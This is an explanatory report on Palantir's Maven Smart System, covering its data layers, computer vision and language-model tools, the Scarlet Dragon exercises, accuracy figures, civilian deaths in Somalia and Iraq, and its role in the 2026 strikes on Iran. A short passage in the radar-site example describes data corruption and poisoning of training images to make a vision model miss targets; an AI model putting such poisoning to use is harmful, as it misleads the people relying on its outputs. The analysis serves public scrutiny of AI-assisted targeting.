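# The Maven Smart System and its use for targeting in the Iran war of 2026

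## What the Maven Smart System is and how US forces choose targets

The Maven Smart System (Maven) is software that US military staff use to view intelligence on a single map and to manage targets, from the first sighting to the assessment after a strike. The data-analysis company Palantir builds it. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to apply machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to military intelligence. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classes Maven as a decision support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends options, which a person may accept or reject. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that runs US operations in the Middle East, has used Maven in the war with Iran. In November 2026, two analysts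 warned that enemies will respond to such systems by corrupting the data they use.

The war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The US calls its campaign Operation Epic Fury. In June President Trump signed a deal at Versailles that allowed 60 days to end the war and reach an accord on Iran's nuclear programme, according to WTOP News' August report *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). By 23 November, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled, the US said it was blockading Iranian ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the first weeks.

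### From a commander's request to a strike

Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* has described the order in which a US headquarters works, and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists it as six steps. Assessing the strike afterward is a seventh step.

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario, such as suppressing air defences along a coast.
2. The intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets. Proposing a place, object or person as a possible target is target nomination, and at this point nobody has approved anything. The directorate also draws up the no-strike list, the record of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces must not attack.
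3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches each target with a munition that is available and suits it.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the various strikes. Under the law of armed conflict the main issues are whether the target is a military one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The lawyer advises and the commander decides.
5. The strategy and plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, which fixes what forces will attack, in what order and to what end.
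6. The operations directorate turns the plan into air tasking orders, which tell each unit what to hit, with what, and when.
7. Analysts carry out a battle damage assessment, the judgement of what the strike hit and with what effect. A target that survived may go back on the list.

Joshi's sequence has no separate step for target validation, the check that a nominated target is what the records say it is and that the law permits an attack on it. Probasco describes a sequence that soldiers practise in exercises, which does include this check. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter them down to the lawful and valid ones, rank them, assign them to firing units and fire. The two accounts probably describe different tempos, with Joshi's covering a campaign that staff plan in advance and Probasco's a target that turns up during the fighting. The difference matters particularly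 for planned campaigns, because a target can stay in a database for years after someone last looked at it, and a check made when it was nominated may be of little use by the time of the strike.

Pentagon policy still requires that humans select all targets, Defense One notes. Maven's part is to shorten the work around each selection.

### The layers of the software

Staff used to do that work on many separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives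 the fullest public description of Maven and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

Maven's bottom layer is its data feeds. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 of them in 2024, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The feeds include drone video, satellite photographs, ground radar, intercepted signals, documents and synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radio waves and so works at night and through cloud. Some feeds hold records rather than live observations, such as the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, according to Defense One. Others track the positions, fuel and weapons of US aircraft and ships. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer,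 told Congress that Maven teams had added new sources of intercepted signals during the war and had met CENTCOM's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Adding sources this quickly presumably leaves little time to check how reliable they are.

These feeds contain different kinds of data. A listening post reports a frequency, a bearing and a time; a database holds a name, a category and a pair of coordinates; a drone sends video. Manufacturers built many of the platforms around their own data formats, and analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Maven combines the feeds using a common data model, or ontology, which is a fixed list of the kinds of thing that matter (a site, a vehicle, a unit, a weapon), the properties each kind can have and the ways they connect. Engineers write a translation from each feed into the model, so that an intercept,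 a photograph and an old database entry can all attach to the same object on the map, where every other part of Maven can use them. One risk is that a ten-year-old record and an image taken that morning appear under the same label, so the user has to look for the dates.

Computer vision is machine learning that detects and labels objects in images and video. People draw boxes around the objects in a large set of pictures and name them. The model adjusts itself until its boxes match theirs, and then it runs on unlabelled pictures. This helps with volumes of imagery that people could not review themselves. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS researchers that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Project Maven had about 150,000 labelled images by the end of 2017, and its training set later included at least four million. The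 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the early work as a repeated cycle in which labelling, model-building and user feedback happened at the same time. Models need continued work because one that does well in some conditions can do worse in others. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm's performance dropped when the weather changed, and that they then worked with the developers to improve it.

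On the user's screen, a yellow box surrounds a possible target and a blue one marks friendly forces or a no-strike area. Staff can confirm or reject the labels. Detections they want to pursue go to the Target Workbench, where they approve or disapprove targets, rank them and send them to the units or weapons systems that will attack. In the version Probasco studied, the software sends each request up the chain of command for approval and can store damage assessments afterwards. A user's role and clearance determine what appears on the screen, so allied officers can use the same platform as Americans without seeing everything Americans see.

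Maven's recommender pairs targets with weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a target the software has detected, compares nearby aircraft or other assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike. Stanley, who showed the sequence at a Palantir conference in March 2026, described it as "Left click, right click, left click." CSIS says Maven also displays information on civilian populations, but the criteria CSIS reports from the demonstrations all concern the attacker's side. How much the recommendations account for people near the target is not public.

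The newest layer is a large language model, an AI model trained on text that can summarise, answer questions and operate other software. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects it to Maven. Staff can use a tool called Maven Threads to upload documents and ask questions about them in plain English. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people who don't code build functions that run on the model. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may release to allies. When the war began, the model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since ordered removed from its systems.

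Accounts differ on how much this layer affects the choice of targets. Defense One treats it as an add-on because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate large language models and because Claude, according to Joshi, helps to synchronise the other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, described a larger role to Manson. He said language models help analysts to interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Both men may be right, but a model that finds a pattern in thousands of detections affects where an analyst looks next, even if it never recommends a target.

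### One radar site, step by step

This example uses a fictional coastal radar site that stands in the way of an air raid. CSIS, Probasco and Defense One describe the functions it illustrates.

The commander asks for options against the air defences along forty kilometres of coast. Maven can show the map and the positions of friendly forces, but the commander decides what the strikes are meant to achieve.

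An intelligence analyst opens the area in Maven. The system displays a 2019 database record of an air-surveillance radar on a headland, two intercepts from last week of a signal in the right frequency band, and a satellite image from yesterday on which the computer-vision model has drawn a yellow box round a mast and a trailer. The analyst has to decide whether the box is right, whether the signal came from this headland or the next one along, and whether the three pieces of evidence together show one working radar. The language model can help by listing every recorded emission from the site over the past month. Once satisfied, the analyst nominates the target. A second officer validates it by checking whether the radar is still there, who else uses the buildings, and which nearby sites are on the no-strike list. The list includes a clinic 300 metres to the east, which Maven shows inside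 a blue box.

The recommender reads the positions, fuel and loads of the aircraft and ships within reach. It ranks a fighter twenty minutes away above a cruise missile that would take fifty. The weaponeer chooses the fighter but gives it a smaller bomb than it would normally carry for such a job, because of the clinic. The lawyer sees the same file, which includes the distance to the clinic and an estimate of how many people are inside at different hours. The lawyer advises that a strike at night would endanger fewer of them, and the commander accepts this advice.

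Planners then consider the radar together with the other targets and the aircraft's routes. They put the radar first because the bombers cannot safely cross the coast until it is gone. Operations staff write the order, which assigns a squadron, a weapon and a time, and an authorized officer approves the strike in the workbench.

Afterwards Maven displays drone video and a new satellite image, and the feed of intercepts shows that the signal has stopped. An analyst still has to judge whether the radar was destroyed or its crew switched it off, since either would stop the signal.

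People make every decision in this sequence, as the policy requires. None of them has seen the headland in person, and they base each decision on material that software has gathered and often ranked.

The same site can show how a wrong target might get through. Suppose the crew towed the radar away in 2023 and a fishing cooperative moved into the buildings. The 2019 record would then be stale data, meaning that it was once true but nobody has updated it. If an intruder had changed the coordinates in the record, that would be data corruption, which is any deliberate change to data that leads its users to wrong conclusions. Data poisoning is data corruption that targets the material an AI model learns from. For example, mislabelled training pictures might cause the computer-vision model to miss radar trailers across the whole country.

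Reviewers can also make mistakes. An analyst may accept a yellow box wrongly drawn round a water tank because the boxes are usually right. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. An analyst who has seen too many such errors may start to reject correct detections, which is called algorithm aversion. Warning staff about automation bias may well lead to more algorithm aversion.

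### From Google's video project to 100,000 users

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven with a memo of 26 April 2017. It began with the narrow task of analysing drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching it, Stanley told Congress, and the engineers thought a model could alert them when something of interest appeared. Google supplied early technology and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Its work was on image analysis, and estimates put its contract at about $9 million, against initial funding of $70 million for the programme, so Defense One probably gives it too much credit in saying it designed Maven. Palantir stepped in soon after Google left. The software that staff use today was developed later, largely in exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. The exercises also tested how much the software sped up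 targeting. By Probasco's count, at least 21 companies took part in that work.

In September 2024 Palantir announced an Army Research Laboratory contract for Maven worth up to nearly $100 million over five years. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending limit on its main Maven contract with the company from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon has requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a companion platform for managing battles.

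Some sources date Maven's status as a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition programme recorded in the Pentagon's budget, to 2023 and others to 2026, because they are referring to different things. In 2022 the Biden administration divided the work between two offices. The NGA took the imagery side, including the production of computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. Project Maven, under the NGA, became a program of record in November 2023. That seems to have done little to secure the software's future, since Probasco wrote in August 2024 that its long-term prospects were unclear. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for the Maven Smart System itself. His memo moved oversight of the system to the CDAO within 30 days and set a deadline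 of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, for the new status. On 22 September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change as something Feinberg had directed. In November the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in a notice carried by Newsroom America.

Published counts of Maven's users differ. Manson reported close to 25,000 US personnel in March 2026. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that about 50,000 people had been using Maven in January and that the number had since passed 100,000. Stanley testified in May that there were more than 50,000 users after a fourfold increase, but he did not say when the increase began. Manson's figure is probably the outlier because it comes from a book, so the count must have been made some months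 before printing. According to CSIS, Palantir claims that the user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, the 20,000 users reported in May 2025 would have grown to almost exactly Mazol's 50,000 by January 2026 and to about 127,000 by September. Mazol linked the growth to the war, but the earlier trend might have taken the number past 100,000 anyway.

CENTCOM had about 13,000 Maven accounts in 2024, but only some 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week. If the proportion is similar across the armed forces, the regular users in late 2026 number in the low tens of thousands.

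Many of Maven's newer uses are unrelated to targeting. Stanley said it now also handles data on logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgets (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). On 1 October, an expansion of the Marine Corps' licences opened the software to every command in the service (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). US Army instructors have developed a standard eight-hour course for the soldiers who will operate Maven. Stanley told Congress that the remaining question was how to scale such tools to the department's more than three million potential users.

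## Exercises and strikes before the Iran war, 2017 to 2025

Most published figures on Maven's performance cover speed and staffing, and come from exercises that began at an army base in North Carolina. Accuracy figures are fewer and older. US forces also used Maven's algorithms in combat from 2017, but have rarely said which strikes involved them.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which keeps units ready to deploy at short notice, began the Scarlet Dragon series in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in its headquarters basement, according to the Department of War. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an evening that summer when the corps's soldiers were studying satellite images that an AI program had just scanned. The program proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, the soldiers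 agreed, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, described the series' first formal exercise, held in late 2020, in a talk that Army Times reported in August 2024 (*This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*). An algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, a little over twelve hours. Cogbill said that by 2024 it took less than one minute.

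The corps held its next three exercises in 2021, according to Army Times' *Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*. In March it practised tasks that combine land, air and other forces. In June it doubled the number of units and platforms. The fourth exercise added large amounts of data from an intelligence agency, but bad weather kept the strikes virtual. The corps' chief data officer, Colonel Melissa Solsbury, said at that exercise that the time to move data "from sensor to shooter" had fallen by nearly 50 percent since the first one, according to the Potomac Officers Club. If Solsbury and Cogbill were using the same measure, passing a target still took about six hours in 2021, and the time fell to under a minute later.

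It isn't clear which steps the 743 minutes covered. Cogbill said the early exercises involved taking in data, running AI on it to identify potential targets, and passing those targets digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). If the 743 minutes covered all of that, the improvement is enormous. If they covered only the last step, much of the time may have gone into getting systems to exchange data for the first time, a problem engineers mostly have to solve once. Either way, the target was a dummy standing in the open on the corps' own base, so nobody had to find out whether civilians lived nearby.

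Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, a team that handled targets needing a quick strike. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20. CSIS calls this comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

Probasco does not say what "performance" meant (targets per hour, time per target or something else), and considers details of how the military applies the system unfit for publication. The conditions also differed, since the 2003 cell worked through an actual invasion, against an enemy trying to hide, while the corps was working on practice targets. Satellites and communications improved over those twenty years, which would have cut the number of staff needed even without Maven. Some of the work has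 presumably also moved to the companies that build the algorithms and the people who label images for them. A hundredfold difference is large enough that Maven probably does save a great deal of labour even after such corrections, but the factor of 100 shouldn't be taken literally. The corps also collaborated on the study, supplying data and access, so the study is well informed but not an independent audit.

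Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. One officer has estimated, without a timed trial, being able to make 80 target decisions an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. At the faster rate, 1,000 decisions an hour would take twelve or thirteen people doing nothing else.

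Making 1,000 decisions an hour had been a goal, but in 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director of the NGA, described it as something Maven could already do, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Whitworth also said that the 20-person team had exceeded the 2003 cell, while Probasco had written only that the team matched it. Airwars cites no test to support either statement.

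Rates in actual operations were much lower. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to send Ukrainian forces "points of interest", which often gave the elevation, time and slightly imprecise location of a possible target. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its record day, or about eleven an hour. The supply of Russian targets and the limits on what the US government would share may have held the number down, so the record is a poor measure of the software's maximum speed, though it suggests that processing time was not always what limited the rate.

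An anonymous NGA official gave Manson a broader estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and large language models made it five times faster again. CSIS repeats this estimate and also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it offers no data on wrong targets to support that conclusion.

None of these figures shows how many targets were correct. General Michael Kurilla, the corps' commander, judged the project by how efficient targeting became, which gave developers freedom to change their plans but also made speed the goal. The programme hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously, so accuracy results very likely exist, but Probasco does not publish any. On accuracy, Probasco notes only that operators switched algorithms off when they saw their performance becoming less accurate.

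### How often the algorithms were right

In December 2017 the Maven team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to label video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. The earliest public figure for its accuracy was about 80 percent in identifying people, vehicles and types of building, a week into combat trials. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported the figure, citing Defense One.

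Manson's later reporting is much less favorable to Maven. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation that cites Manson, reports that the first models' accuracy was below 30 percent, and sometimes below 10 percent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

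Part of the disagreement may come from the word "accuracy", which can mean the share of real objects that a model finds or the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose 100 vehicles pass under a drone and the model draws 170 boxes, 80 of them around actual vehicles. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but more than half of its boxes are wrong. A missed launcher may survive to fire, while a false box takes up an analyst's time and, if the analyst accepts it, could lead to a strike on the wrong object. The published percentages come without definitions, so treating them as a trend would be a mistake.

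Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts did, and much less accurately in bad conditions. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as known problems, and reports that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts like those of western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022 the programme cut its algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Some of the discarded ones may have been duplicates or irrelevant to that war, but the size of the cut suggests that many did not work well enough.

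These figures are all out of date. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, and CSIS wrote in 2026 that by all accounts Maven's performance had improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, though it gave no newer accuracy figure. Comparing a model with an analyst also leaves out the person who checks the model's labels. A model that is less accurate than an analyst on any given image can still be useful if it points to images that nobody would otherwise have opened.

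### Maven in combat

Robert Work had wanted the algorithms in the field by the end of 2017, and the team met his deadline. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of an investigation that The Intercept also published, reports that the algorithms went to Iraq, Syria and Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia from which US special forces were fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Somalia suited the team partly because it had first trained its models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, and partly because, Manson writes, the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

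Kraus reports that the special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. By the end of 2018, Maven had reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, though many potential users were still reluctant to use it.

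Maven also detected something people had missed in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's role. A survivor, Barakat, told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. Helicopter fire killed both friends and took off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

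If Barakat's account is true, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle in Barisha, and the mistake was in the judgement about who was inside. A detection score would not measure that kind of mistake. A better detector might even make such mistakes more common by bringing more vehicles and people to a commander's attention during a raid.

The first public statement tying Maven to particular strikes came in February 2024. On the night of 2 February, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three people at a US base in Jordan. CENTCOM said the targets included command centres, rocket launchers and supply facilities of Iranian-backed militias. Iraq's government said the strikes had also hit its own security forces and civilian sites. Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision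 had helped locate possible threats. Moore said the main benefit of algorithms was speed. Around this time, CENTCOM also used Maven against targets in Yemen and to locate hostile vessels in the Red Sea.

One of the February strikes hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. In late 2024 the Pentagon judged that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not", and in July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Newswav's repost of reporting by The Independent. An Air Force general had sent the family a letter of condolence in January 2025.

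When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson first answered that there was "no indication" of its use at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. If CENTCOM cannot tell which strikes used the algorithms, the lack of any indication doesn't show that this one was planned without them. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, whose main purpose is to establish whether a strike harmed civilians, and has found none that investigated the technology used to choose the target. Moore's remarks don't settle the matter either, since computer vision could have contributed to the list as a whole without flagging that particular car.

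### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Because records of individual strikes contain so little detail, Shabibi looked for a pattern across many strikes. The November 2026 analysis uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The table gives the counts reported in Bot Mutiny and the ratios calculated from them.

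| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |
| Civilians killed per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

The greater number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for about 19. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

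The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also less certain than it looks. The share went from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. With counts this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. The rise should not be dismissed, but the evidence for growth in the number of strikes is much stronger.

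Looser rules for strikes could also explain that growth. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi names all of these as other factors.

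The timing suggests that the rules governing strikes affected their number more than Maven did. US strikes in Somalia had already risen from 14 a year under President Obama to a record 29 in 2017, according to a Bureau of Investigative Journalism archive hosted by Airwars, and Maven arrived only that December. Common Dreams reports 63 strikes in 2019 alone, then 51 in all four years of President Biden's term, when Maven was spreading through the armed forces. Strikes then passed the 2019 record in Trump's second term. If the software were the main driver, there should have been many more strikes under Biden.

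People who examined the strikes at the time also blamed policy. Amnesty International investigated five strikes that killed 14 people in the Lower Shabelle region, and argued that the broader mandate had created the conditions for such incidents, as The Intercept (2019) reported. US Africa Command disputed retired general Donald Bolduc's account of its targeting standards but declined to elaborate, citing operational security. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a senior Somali security official said there was not enough intelligence to justify the strikes. Looser rules would be especially dangerous in that situation, because requiring near certainty stops many strikes when information is poor.

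Maven could still have added to the total, because software affects how many targets commanders can find within the rules on what they may strike. Shabibi notes that one would expect more strikes from a programme meant to find more targets faster. But the date Maven arrived is a weak guide to how much anyone used it. The operators at Baledogle disconnected the software at first, so the "after" period includes an unknown length of time when Maven could neither have caused harm nor prevented it.

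It would help to use the same records to look separately at the months between the loosening of the rules and December 2017, which fall in the "before" period but had the new rules and no Maven. If the share of strikes that harmed civilians had already risen in those months, the case against the software would weaken further, and if it rose only later, the case would be stronger. But there may have been too few strikes in those months to show much.

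Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007. The minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 for just four years, more than the lower figure for the entire campaign. The two must use different categories, and the analysis probably includes strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility. Much of the data from before 2019 comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the record-keeper changed during the "after" period, which might have affected how many incidents the records contain.

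Official figures for civilian casualties are inadequate. By early 2020 Africa Command had acknowledged only two in more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed by a strike near El Buur in April 2018. Its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). The Pulitzer Center (2023) reported that the Pentagon's investigation of the El Buur strike found that those involved had followed standard procedures. If so, the procedures themselves allowed the deaths, which is another reason to examine the rules, whether or not an algorithm had any part in the strike.

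Shabibi claims that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say it does, but does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The objections above do not refute this narrower claim. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. One member of the Maven team has argued that a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, carried out without Maven, would not have killed ten Afghan civilians if resistance at Google had not delayed the technology. That is possible, since an algorithm might detect a child in a video that a tired analyst misses. Testing this argument, or the opposite suspicion that Maven increases harm, would require knowing which strikes used the algorithms, which the Pentagon rarely discloses.

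## The opening weeks of the strikes on Iran in 2026

Officials spoke more openly about the use of AI in the Iran campaign than in earlier strikes. The head of CENTCOM praised AI tools in a video during the bombing, and the Pentagon's AI chief later credited Maven with helping US forces hit 13,000 targets. But the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the conflict, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Accounts of Maven's role therefore rely on totals, anonymous sources and a court filing about gas turbines.

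### The count and the pace

The strikes began at 1:15 a.m. Washington time on 28 February, according to Minot Daily News (2026). US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), which Bloomberg published on 5 March. Most of the later counts come from Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander. Israel National News quoted his figure for the first 100 hours, DefenseScoop the figure for 11 March, and The Jerusalem Post the announcement of the 10,000th target two weeks later. The final total comes from a White House accounting of 8 April, summarised in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The daily averages below are calculated from these counts.

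| Point in the campaign | US targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Just under 100 hours (4 March) | nearly 2,000 | about 330 |
| 11 March | more than 5,500 | about 500 |
| 25 March | 10,000 | about 320 |
| 38 days (early April) | more than 13,000 | about 240 |

The campaign almost certainly hit its 13,000th target later than the end of the first month, the date given in some accounts, including the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). It hit its 10,000th target on 25 March, so reaching 13,000 by 28 March would have taken 1,000 strikes a day, a pace it otherwise reached only on its first day.

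The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, a third of the opening rate. A target list prepared in advance would produce this drop, because forces can hit everything on it at once and then have to find more. Surprise would also produce it, as would crews and aircraft being freshest on the first day.

It is unclear what counts as one target. In the first four days, US forces used barely more than one munition per target. Israel had made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by about 11 March, according to an Israeli official quoted in a Washington Post article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The US may have counted each building or launcher separately, while Israel may have counted a whole base as one target. A target listed as "struck" was not necessarily destroyed, and the White House total does not show how many targets survived.

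### Why 86 seconds is not a review time

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. One officer estimated a rate of 80 decisions an hour with Maven and 30 without it. At those rates, a thousand decisions would take 12.5 officer-hours with Maven, or less than 40 minutes for a team of twenty, and about 33 officer-hours without it. A small staff could get through them in a day either way. If those estimates are roughly right, most of the labour must have gone into gathering the evidence, matching weapons to targets and coordinating the aircraft, rather than approving the targets.

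The 86 seconds is the average gap between one target and the next, not the time somebody spent on each target. Strikes could come at that rate whether people had spent hours or minutes on each one. If ten analysts had worked eight-hour days on the list for sixty days before the war, they would have spent 4,800 hours on it, or nearly five hours per target. If twenty officers had reviewed the whole list in a single eight-hour shift, they would have spent 160 hours, or less than ten minutes per target.

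Much of the first day's target list was probably drawn up before the war. Defense One describes Maven as identifying possible targets both before and during a conflict, and the Washington Post's sources described its suggestions as part of the planning for a possible strike. The White House total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Staff can study a factory for years, but they have only minutes to review a mobile missile launcher that appears on a drone feed, because it may be gone in half an hour. An average review time across both kinds of target would not describe either well.

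Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review a target package is "exceedingly small". That is plausible for targets found during the fighting, but he gave no figures. With targets prepared long in advance, the risk is instead that analysts rely on an out-of-date record, even if they have studied the site at length. Officials have reportedly blamed such a record for the strike on the school in Minab on the first day.

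### Who has said that Maven was involved

The Washington Post published the first detailed account on 4 March. In The News' version, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), three people familiar with Maven said that it was providing real-time targeting and helping to prioritize targets. A week later the Post cited five people who said that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven. In Bloomberg's report of 5 March, CENTCOM confirmed on the record that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that the tools help soldiers "make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*.

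In his video of 11 March, Cooper said that AI tools could cut processes that had taken hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He referred to "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not name Maven. Officials named it in May, when Stanley told Congress that Maven and a second system, the War Data Platform, had "enabled" US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. According to Breaking Defense, Stanley also told a technology conference that the operation had "leveraged" Maven for 13,000 targets in 38 days.

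Maven's involvement is well established, but how much it contributed is unclear. Stanley's figure is the same as the White House's total for the entire campaign, so it is not a count of the targets that Maven found or recommended. If every target passed through Maven before reaching a squadron, then Maven "enabled" every strike in that sense, including strikes on bunkers that analysts had entered in a database years before the software existed. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 began as software suggestions.

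Stanley also testified that targeting timelines had gone "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures are probably for different tasks. A search through intelligence reports can finish in seconds, but people at several headquarters need hours to agree on a plan, so the second figure is the better guide to how fast a campaign can adapt.

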